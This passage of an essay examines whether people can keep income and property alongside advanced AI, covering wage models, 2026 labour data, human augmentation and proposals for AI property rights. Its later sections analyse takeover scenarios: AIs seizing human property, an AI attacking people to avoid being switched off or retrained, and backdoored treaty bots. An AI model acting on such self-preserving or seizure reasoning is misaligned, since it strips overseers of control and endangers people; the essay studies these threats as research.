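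Physical work may be the bottleneck that lasts longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's assumptions so that physical tasks cost much more to automate than mental ones, and finds that labour can then keep a positive share of income even if computing power grows without limit. The idea goes back to Moravec's observation that things people do without thinking, such as seeing, are hard for machines. How long this protects wages depends on the price of robots, and Korinek and Suh expected progress in robotics to affect manual jobs much as it affects office work.

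### The comparison with horses

Horses also kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their numbers still fell sharply. Smith explains that feed became cheaper, but stables took up city land and horses took up people's time, and that land and time could earn more in other uses. The wage formula applies to horses as well. If an engine does a day's hauling for $2 and a horse costs $3 a day to keep, the owner loses money on the horse.

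Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that people would share this fate only if three conditions held at once: AI worked without any human involvement, there was more computing power than tasks for it, and creating new tasks cost more than they were worth. Creating a task includes describing exactly what somebody wants, supplying the right data and checking the result. If an AI's attempt at a task is worth 90 cents and creating the task costs 60, firms will keep creating tasks and will pay up to 30 cents for the computing power to attempt each one. Because computing power then has a price, people who save some of it can be paid for doing so. If creating a task costs 95 cents, firms stop creating tasks, spare machines stand idle and the least knowledgeable workers lose their jobs.

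Garicano uses radiology as an example of work where AI still needs people. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and within a year AI models were beating them on some tests. Yet by 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels, because real cases vary more than test images do and someone has to take responsibility for a diagnosis. This is good evidence that AI needs more than skill at a job's central task to replace the worker. It is weaker evidence about the long run, since machines may learn to handle unusual cases and the law could stop requiring a person to take responsibility. Garicano also shows only that wages stay above zero, not that they would be enough to live on.

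The comparison with horses fails in other ways. Horses owned nothing, so higher land prices could only hurt them, whereas a person who owns a house gains when land prices rise. People can also vote to tax the owners of machines. They are customers as well as workers, and employers do not decide how many of them are born. These differences are large, but most of them give people income from property or taxes rather than wages, so horses are still a fairly good comparison for people as workers. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

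### Evidence from the labour market in 2026

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed US payroll records up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

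The 19 per cent is the gap between young people's employment in the most exposed occupations and in the others. Since November 2022, it had fallen by about 11 per cent in the first group and grown by about 10 per cent in the second, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. Roughly half the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, not from lost jobs. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay had changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the task itself. Where it mainly assists the worker, employment was level or rising, especially for experienced staff.

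French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

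Call centres are a harder test, because much of the work is conversation, which current AI does well. According to *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a call handled by a person costs between $2 and $10, while an AI agent would cost pennies. Dozens of startups have raised billions of dollars to automate these calls but have not yet managed it. In May the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI might help overseas call centres, since better translation lets companies hire workers in more countries. If so, AI could reduce call-centre jobs in one country and add them in another.

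None of these studies isolates the effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, partly predates the wide use of generative AI, and is smaller in national surveys. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

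Better data would remove some of these doubts but not settle the long-run question. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise until shortly before they collapse, so one would expect a healthy labour market in 2026 whether or not a collapse is coming. Falling demand for beginners could likewise be the start of a general decline or a painful adjustment like earlier ones. The pay of experienced workers in the most automated occupations would be more informative, because if it began to follow the price of computing power, the wage limit would have started to apply.

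### Work that only a person can sell

The wage limit assumes that a machine can supply the same thing as the worker, which it cannot when the customer is paying to have a person do the work. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps for people "nostalgic", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

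Even a small amount of such demand could raise total wages if it grew with the economy. Suppose the economy becomes a hundred times larger and 5 per cent of income goes to work that only people can sell. Labour's share of income would have fallen from about 60 per cent to 5, but total wages would have risen more than eightfold, from about 0.6 to 5 times the economy's original income.

Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch", and treats the human touch as something that enough computing power can outweigh. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so for sport or live concerts, where the performer is a large part of what the audience pays for. Korinek and Suh mention two ways in which nostalgic jobs could disappear.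 If machines became demonstrably fairer than human judges, it might be hard to defend leaving verdicts to people, and if robots became indistinguishable from people, customers could no longer tell which they were paying for. The evidence from call centres is mixed. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* reports that callers strongly prefer human agents and that some companies rehired staff soon after letting them go, but it attributes the slow pace of automation mainly to the technology not being ready, so callers may only be objecting to machines that work badly.

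In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith argued that at the limit of what technology makes possible, biological human labour would be wildly uncompetitive for almost every kind of work. Anyone who wants it to remain important, he said, would have to accept severe constraints on competition. He was impatient with the reply that everyone will want a human priest or poet, remarking that "everyone" here means humans who apparently still have the power to pay.

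Supporters of that reply can grant that machines would be better at nearly everything, since a customer who wants a human poet is not choosing on efficiency. But the customer still needs money to pay the poet. In the earlier example of relative loss, people held about 2.2 per cent of all wealth after fifty years. If their income followed their wealth and they spent a tenth of it on one another's work, while the machine-run firms bought none, wages would make up about 0.2 per cent of all income. If people owned the firms, wages could be far higher. So demand for human work can spread income from people who own assets to people who own none, but it cannot make up for people as a whole owning very little.

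## The case for raising human ability to keep pace

If demand for human work cannot stop people's share of wealth from shrinking, people could try to become better competitors. In 1993 Vinge thought that improving people was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI. He argued that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", so adding to a working mind should be easier than understanding one well enough to build another. The argument was reasonable, but it assumed that engineers would have to understand human thought before they could build AI. Instead, they got capable AI by training large networks on data.

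A newer argument starts from that success. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, an openly speculative essay, argues that brains and large AI models represent knowledge in similar ways, so a fairly simple translation could connect them. The connection would be a brain–computer interface, which passes signals between a brain and a computer. Someone with a good enough interface could add a language or a professional skill as a ready-made module, and would benefit from each improvement in AI instead of falling further behind. The essay predicts that such interfaces will be feasible within a few decades and says that people will need to merge with machines to compete with them.

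Merging with machines is the best case for augmentation, because it would give people a share in the machines' rate of improvement. The difficulty is how much of the merged mind would still be the person. By Amdahl's law, someone who does a tenth of their thinking in nerve cells can think at most ten times faster, however fast the rest is. For a hundredfold speed-up, the brain could do no more than a hundredth of the thinking. A merged person would therefore be either fairly slow or mostly machine. Some might accept being mostly machine if their brain still made the important decisions, but they would then be in much the same position as an unaided human with a very good AI.

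### Brain implants

Current implants are far more modest. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a robot placed fine electrode threads in the part of Arbaugh's brain that controls movement. Arbaugh used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth, but he can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

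In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell its brain implant. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies by then. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible for the trial. Neuralink did not announce how many people will take part or when the trial will end.

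Arbaugh gains enormously from his implant, but nobody has yet shown a gain for someone with working hands. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the book's website, that a screen already puts information from the internet into a person's brain. An implant would have to do better than the eyes. To load a skill, it would have to fit new knowledge into what the person already believes and can do, and scientists are a long way from knowing how the brain stores either. Vinge estimated that a link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but the eye already takes in vastly more than the 10 bits a second that reach behaviour. He also doubted that a dense grid of receivers would work in an adult brain. He suggested growing the connection along with the brain,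 starting with animal embryos, but in people this would lengthen the delay by the years a child takes to grow up.

Others hope to avoid surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes joining Conduit, which trains AI models to turn brain signals recorded from outside the skull into text. Bashkansky expects thought to become the main way of instructing AI within a couple of years, and imagines a morning in 2027 when a researcher looks at some charts for ten seconds and the system sends an AI agent a 22-word instruction to relabel them. That is 2.2 words a second, about the speed of a very good typist. Typing the instruction would take about another ten seconds, so skipping that step makes this part of the job roughly twice as fast. Many people would pay for that, but even in this optimistic scenario the researcher still reads and decides at ordinary human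 speed.

### Choosing and editing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already choose between embryos by estimated intelligence. Companies read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score. The American company Nucleus Genomics calculates that the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. Parents who choose the top embryo should expect a smaller gain, about 7.2 points over an average embryo, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

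A short formula gives nearly the same result:

expected gain = m × 15 × √(r²/2).

Here m is the expected lead of the best embryo over the average one, in standard deviations (about 1.54 for ten embryos). The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves that share because full siblings have about half the genetic variation of unrelated people. Nucleus's model explained about 19 per cent, so the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.095, or about 7.1 points.

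More embryos or a better score would help less than one might hope. With the same score, choosing from a hundred embryos would gain about 12 points and choosing from a thousand about 15. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern assumed a much better score, explaining 33 per cent of the variation, and still put the upper bound for ten embryos at 9 points.

All these figures are calculations, since nobody has followed children chosen in this way into adulthood. In September 2026 a US advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus is appealing. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also argues that scores for cognitive traits often predict much less well within families. Nucleus tested its model on some 40,000 siblings, which largely answers this criticism, but all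 of them had European ancestry. Porneso (2026) warns in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that such scores are less accurate for people of other ancestries and can lose accuracy as living conditions change between generations. Porneso also notes that the method works best with ten or more viable embryos, which makes it a poor fit for infertile couples.

Even a small average gain could matter to science if enough parents took part. If a whole generation gained 7.2 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 170. But an embryo chosen in late 2026 will be born in 2027 and is unlikely to be working as a researcher before the late 2040s. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, it will double about twice before the child is born.

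Editing could in principle go further than selection, because it does not depend on which variants the parents have. In work reported in June 2026, scientists at Columbia University changed the DNA of human embryos by base editing. Moran explains in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that this method avoids the chromosome damage that the older CRISPR method can cause by cutting both strands. The startup Origin Genomics wants to repair genes that cause disease (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Raising intelligence would be a much larger task, because each variant contributes so little that an editor would have to change a great many at once. Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing on this scale "may be quite a few years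 away".

Editing embryos also requires more knowledge than selecting them. A variant can be useful for choosing an embryo merely because it tends to occur alongside another variant that affects the trait, in which case changing it would achieve nothing. Porneso points out that almost all the variants in these scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, and that researchers struggle to establish which ones affect the trait.

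### Brain emulation

Brain emulation would replace slow nerve cells altogether. If Hanson's guess is right that emulations would run at a thousand times human speed, the gain would be far larger than any implant or embryo selection could produce.

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so all of this gain is projected. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is also only a start, because it does not show how strongly each cell affects the next or how those effects change with experience. Biologists mapped the 302 nerve cells of a small roundworm in 1986, but decades later they still had no model that reproduced everything the worm does.

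Any date for the first human emulation would be a guess. AI might make it happen sooner, but an AI able to do that would already be far ahead of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly worry that if biologists tried to decode the brain's "data formats", AI researchers might learn enough from half-understood results to improve their machines before the biologists finished. And a person who survived the scan would still have the same slow brain, while their faster copy might not share its gains with them.

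### The horse and the Model T

Yudkowsky and Soares favour augmentation but think it has no realistic chance of keeping people level with unrestrained AI. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the mass-market Model T. Engineers might one day build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but even if they had started twenty years before the Model T, they would not have succeeded before the car or at about the same time.

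The analogy is about which technology arrives first, and the dates support it. Implants are still used to treat patients, and emulation has no expected arrival date. Embryo selection takes two decades to yield about seven IQ points, which is too slow to keep up with machines that improve every few months.

Unlike horses, which could not drive the cars that replaced them, people can use the machines that compete with them. Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, and for some years such teams did beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In other work, a better interface might prolong the period in which a human partner is useful, and a few more years would matter to someone earning a living. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this period would last. They ask what use it would be for a person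 to control ten computers by thought if an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

### Holding back AI in the meantime

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want to make people smarter, after governments have shut down frontier AI development. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that the alignment problem is solvable, but not by researchers at today's level, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely looks good. People somewhat smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

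This is consistent with the argument about horses because the enhanced researchers would be working during a halt in AI development. They would only have to become good enough to solve one very hard problem, with years or decades to work on it, instead of having to match machines that never stop improving. Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan cannot run alongside AI development.

If enhancement begins with embryos, governments would have to halt AI development for thirty or forty years, because the researchers would need about twenty years to grow up and perhaps another ten or twenty to do the work. The plan also needs much stronger methods than those now on sale, since in nearly every family, choosing the best of ten embryos would produce someone with far less ability than von Neumann. Yudkowsky and Soares call it very uncertain whether such a plan would work, though they have spoken to biotechnology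 researchers who see promising approaches.

Smarter people might make a halt easier to sustain. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues that they would produce more of the cures and cheap goods that people now hope to get from AI, which would weaken the motive for building it. But a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, describes how augmentation could make AI more dangerous. Most obviously, brilliant people can become brilliant AI developers, and there would be more such people if a halt failed in its twenty-fifth year.

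On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a milder measure than a halt, under which AI companies would agree to limit how capable their systems become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, so augmentation would partly determine how fast machines could advance. If augmentation raised ability by seven points a generation, nearly all the loosening would have to come from better safety methods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

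### The people left unenhanced

Even if augmentation works, some people will refuse it and others will be unable to pay. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which only 61 per cent were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Embryo selection also does nothing for anyone already born.

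These people would face the same contest against enhanced people that unaided humans now face against machines. Suppose the two groups start with equal wealth, which then grows by 4 per cent a year for the enhanced and 2 per cent for the unenhanced. After a century, the unenhanced own about an eighth of the total. If the enhanced instead keep up with machine firms growing at 10 per cent a year, the unenhanced end up with as tiny a share as if they had competed with the machines. More effective augmentation therefore leaves those without it worse off. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, which favours merging, concedes that it makes very little difference in the long run whether "natural" humans compete with AI or with their own posthuman descendants.

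One reply is that it matters a great deal whether enhanced people or machines win. Enhanced people would have unenhanced parents, old friends and perhaps siblings, and would probably care what happened to them. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned", meaning that even the cleverest share the basic social feelings of everyone else. Developers have to create such concern in a machine and cannot be sure they have succeeded. Vinge also hoped that people who stayed unaltered would be treated well, perhaps with the appearance of being in charge.

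But Vinge also feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one descended from predators. Much of history supports his fear, since peoples have taken land from others who had the same kind of brain. Family feeling also weakens over generations. The first enhanced generation would grow up with unenhanced parents, but its great-grandchildren might not know anyone unenhanced.

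The degree of enhancement also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim only for modestly smarter people, and they would still choose visibly altruistic candidates, enhance them slowly and place them in well-designed institutions. Even then, they accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly expanded mind could have even for the person it used to be. So the people who had changed least would be the most likely to care about their unenhanced relatives, but the least able to protect them from anyone who had changed more.

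## The case for relying on property rights and a shared law

Few retired people still do paid work, and most could not defend their savings by force against younger people. They keep their savings because the young live under the same law and have their own reasons to uphold it. Some writers think people could live among much faster machines on similar terms. People would then not need to augment themselves to keep up, as long as the machines had good reasons to leave human property alone.

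### A country to retire to

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want. Most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop around the same time were more willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what matters most. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country where their skills paid well, goods were cheap and the law kept thieves and murderers in check. They would not look for a country of short, sickly people, or choose one from a survey of its inhabitants' opinions.

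Hanson expected that once robots became vastly more capable than people, people would be in the position of a retired emigrant, who can ignore the job market. His argument depends on robots using the same law with people as they use among themselves. Robots could repeal a separate law for humans with little harm to themselves, since none of them would rely on it.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later suggested how contracts could bind robots to the law. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal of proving that AI systems, and any systems they created, would always have benign values. Hanson thought it far easier to enforce contracts in which older generations save for retirement and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced such contracts widely and consistently, later generations might hesitate to break them for fear that the rest of contract law would break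 down too. He also advised people to play down the distinction between "them" and "us".

Hanson observed in a 2012 paper that people in rich countries usually keep retirement promises to non-relatives, though crime, taxes and hyperinflation sometimes reduce the savings. But the young in those countries expect to grow old themselves, and most care about someone who is already old. Machines may have neither reason to treat retired humans well, so their main reason would have to be fear that taking human property would unravel the law they also rely on.

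### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that this fear would be enough. Assadi proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own things, so that they have something to lose if property becomes insecure.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars, and share it out. They could change the constitution to make this legal and would easily win a war. Goodwill towards Alaskans is part of the answer, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that if they did, everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. Secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Once people lose that expectation, it is hard to restore.

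Assadi points to Russia between 1918 and 1921 as evidence of the harm done by losing property rights. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized crops and banned private trade. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The civil war at the time accounts for some of this. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the factories and grew the grain. Filan pressed Assadi on this point, because taking property from people who produce nothing might do far less damage.

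Assadi answers by imagining a world of weak, medium and strong AIs, where people do no useful work and live on rents and dividends. If the strong AIs seize human property, the weak AIs, which can expect to become obsolete one day, will see that owners lose everything once they stop being useful. The weak AIs might then stop saving, demand higher wages or refuse to work for the strong ones. This would raise costs even for an AI that could never become obsolete. *Against Coercion* similarly predicts that AIs will value property rights as protection against one another.

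Assadi's remarks on hunter-gatherers offer part of an answer to the doubt that law would hold without human empathy. In many hunter-gatherer societies, a good hunter has to share the kill, and the others ridicule, shun or eventually murder one who refuses. If people evolved in groups like these, secure private property does not come from human instinct, and minds without human instincts might also find it useful. Assadi thinks even an AI that wanted only paperclips could find it useful, because it could take a job and spend its wages on them.

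Filan asked why a company would spend a fortune training an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi replied that companies would have to train AIs that wanted to pay them back, which gives them a commercial reason to work on alignment. Alternatively, the law could grant the company part of the AI's income. But if companies could reliably train AIs to hand over their wages, they could presumably also train them not to rob people. Assadi accepts this and sees property rights mainly as insurance for later, when new generations of AIs may have drifted from the values of the first.

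### What machines would gain by seizure

A short calculation shows how large the fear of being next has to be. Let h be people's share of all wealth, so that machines own 1 − h. If the machines seize everything, they own the whole, but with an added probability r of later losing it all, perhaps because they turn on one another. On average they keep 1 − r. Seizure pays only if

1 − r > 1 − h, which means r < h.

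If people own 1 per cent of the wealth, an added risk of just over 1 per cent is enough to make seizure not worthwhile for the machines, but if people own half, the added risk has to exceed 50 per cent. Seizure would probably also destroy some wealth through fighting and lost trust, which would lower both thresholds.

| People's share of wealth | Highest added risk at which seizure pays | The same, if seizure destroys 5% of all wealth |
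|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | never pays |
| 2.2% | 2.2% | never pays |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% |

The added risk may also last for as long as the machines remember what they did. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to more than 1 per cent after about a decade.

Alaska fits this calculation well, because it holds less than 1 per cent of American wealth and the other states would gain very little by seizing it. People start out owning nearly everything, so their position would resemble Alaska's only after machines had far outgrown them. In the earlier example of relative loss, people's share fell from half to 2.2 per cent in fifty years. That would make them much less important, but also much safer from seizure. At the start, when there is most to take, people still run the armies and the power stations. The most dangerous time would be in between, if people lost control of these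 before their share had shrunk. It is therefore hard to say how large a share people should try to hold, apart from the question of what they could live on.

The formula treats the machines as one owner making one decision. Filan suggested that each of many AIs might have a small chance, say 0.5 per cent, of starting a seizure, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one starts is about 39 per cent, and with 1,000 it is over 99 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system. A single thief among a thousand honest owners usually goes to prison, so whether the other AIs join in matters more than how many start.

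The formula also leaves out the threat that people could pose to an AI. Filan thought that an early AI's main reason for killing people would be to prevent them from stopping it or building a rival. In that case, attacking people might lower the AI's risks instead of raising them, and owning only a small share of wealth would not protect people.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, deal with this fear directly. Peter Salib is a law professor and Simon Goldstein a philosopher. Under present law a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has reason to strike first, and people have reason to strike before it does. "Attack" here means permanently removing the other side's power to pursue its goals, which for people includes switching the AI off. Salib and Goldstein give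 the choices these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | people 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace.

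Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that they and people can make ordinary exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the victim of a breach would have no court left to go to. In their model each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. They argue that a right not to be switched off would not prevent an attack on its own, because it burdens people without benefiting them, and the AI would expect them to withdraw it. They also want AIs to own property so that courts have something to take as punishment, since a fine would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted.

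The model ignores discounting, the lower value of gains that come later. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges are needed, but that holds only when the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to 3/0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is still worth more. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. This may matter little in practice, because billions of people trading at once could complete 1,667 exchanges very quickly, but with discounting, peace depends on both sides expecting trade to stay valuable for a long time.

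Each side must also trust the other, because attacking remains the best reply to an attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth V in total to the AI, which believes that people will keep the peace with probability p. It gains V × p on average by trading and 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p) by attacking, so trading is better only if

p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

At 5,001, the value after 1,667 exchanges, the AI has to be 99.9 per cent sure that people will keep the peace, but at 10,000 it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Large gains from trade therefore both reward peace and make it safer to trust the other side. Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that this works among people, from an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

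But people must still have something to sell. They could sell land and minerals for a while, but Salib and Goldstein admit that once these were sold, the protection would fail unless human labour was still valuable. They rely on comparative advantage to argue that it could be. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers and pay them in energy, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do the work itself and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". The argument for well-paid jobs has the same weakness, but here people would lose both their wages and the machines' reason for leaving them alone.

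Assadi's argument applies even to owners who do no work, provided that AIs need secure property in their dealings with one another. The two arguments could also apply to different periods. Trade could protect people while they are useful, and after that, AIs could leave people's property alone for fear that their own would be taken next.

Neither proposal gives AIs every right that people have. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the rights to copy themselves, improve themselves and keep their affairs private, because each of these rights could suddenly change the balance of power. They take seriously the danger that AIs will use their new wealth to prepare an attack, and would grant the other rights only on condition that AIs do not. Enforcing this condition against machines that think much faster than the police would be difficult without other machines willing to help.

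### The city of mice

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the whole approach in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the important decisions by running over a board with options written on it. Nobody can say when or how the human residents would take over, but the mice would predictably end up with almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think a world in which people legally own most things and machines do all the thinking would be just as unstable.

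This example is persuasive partly because mice, unlike people, cannot notice a theft or hire a lawyer. But small children and people with severe dementia also own property, and they may be no more able to defend it than a mouse. The law protects them because they are human, even if they cannot defend themselves. People wrote it that way because these owners are their children and parents. Machines could write a law that protected every machine in the same way and left people out.

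Yudkowsky and Soares think machines would respect each other's property and ignore ours. Machines could do this without inconsistency, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without getting a reputation for theft or losing his neighbours' trade. *on owning galaxies*, an essay mocking the idea that today's shareholders will one day own galaxies, makes the same objection and adds that a clever enough machine could get people to sign their property away legally. Other owners' fear of being next would not prevent that, since each sale would look voluntary.

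In a reply to the essay, the writer Scott Alexander said that property could survive for a different reason. If AIs follow their developers' written instructions in the intended spirit, they will not break the law, and the existing order may last because nobody has time to replace it. That is plausible, but it makes property depend on successful alignment, whereas Hanson and Assadi hoped that shared law would protect people even from machines that did not care about them.

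Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that machines would need a general rule against theft. An AI might inspect another's mind to see whether to trust it, or redesign itself so that others could check its mind. Two AIs could supervise the building of a third to represent them both. People could not join such agreements, because they could not tell an honest design from one made to cheat them. If a single AI overtook all the others, it would not need to reassure anyone.

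### Assadi's replies

Assadi expects AIs to cooperate better than people do, but not perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to reach a bargain if one has private information that it cannot reveal without losing an advantage, or if neither can commit to keeping the bargain. Inspection helps with both problems only if the inspector understands what it sees, and today's AI models are opaque even to themselves. A jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, could contain a back door that the weaker party failed to find. This reply is good for now, but it gets weaker if AIs learn to read one another's workings, which many people are trying to teach them to do.

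Assadi also thinks the comparison with animals exaggerates the importance of ability. The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that the reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean pipes. Someone selling ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon leaves the stall alone. This shows that owners can be safe without being equally sophisticated. But police, voters and courts protect the seller, and many of these people are also customers.

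Filan offered pigs as a harder case, because they plainly don't want to die and people kill them without worrying that machines might one day do the same to humans. Assadi answered that pigs don't observe any rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs would know that better AIs were coming. The second point is stronger, though Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk, and so have considered how AIs might judge them, still eat meat.

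This case depends heavily on how AIs enter the economy. Assadi expects a long period in which they are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, so they have to work with people and use the same banks, contracts and courts. By the time people become economically useless, AIs would have savings and habits tied to a system that people built. The results of 2026 fit this expectation so far, since AIs proved a famous theorem but had their open-ended research papers rejected.

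If AI improved fast enough, there would be no time for this. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which r now stands for the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. If AIs do the research, more efficient software makes research faster. With r at 2, each doubling of total effort takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress slows. Assadi puts the chance that r has recently been above 1 at about half, but the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent, because the supply of chips would be fixed during an explosion and AIs would have to generate their own data.

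Assadi wrote this before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The doubled pace METR estimated is far from an explosion, but it makes 5 per cent look low. In the interview, Assadi put the risk of extinction, enslavement or something similar at 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Assadi thought most of the risk that remains with property rights came from one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, outgrowing the rest of the world too quickly to need it.

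### Cherokees, Tasmanians and Indian princes

Conquerors with better technology have rarely taken everything, according to Assadi, who gives three main examples. The historical record supports him only in part.

Assadi grants that the United States took an unusual amount from Native Americans, but considers this a mistake. In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson's policy of teaching tribes to farm on less land and give up the rest was working until Andrew Jackson broke the treaties and taught other tribes not to trust the government. This overstates the contrast between the two presidents. Jefferson's government had promised Georgia in 1802 that it would end Indian land titles there, and Jefferson considered moving eastern tribes across the Mississippi.

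The Cherokees had done nearly everything that gradual integration would require. By the late 1820s they had commercial farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some owned plantations and slaves. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land to white citizens by lottery anyway. In 1838 federal troops began to force the Cherokees west, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died.

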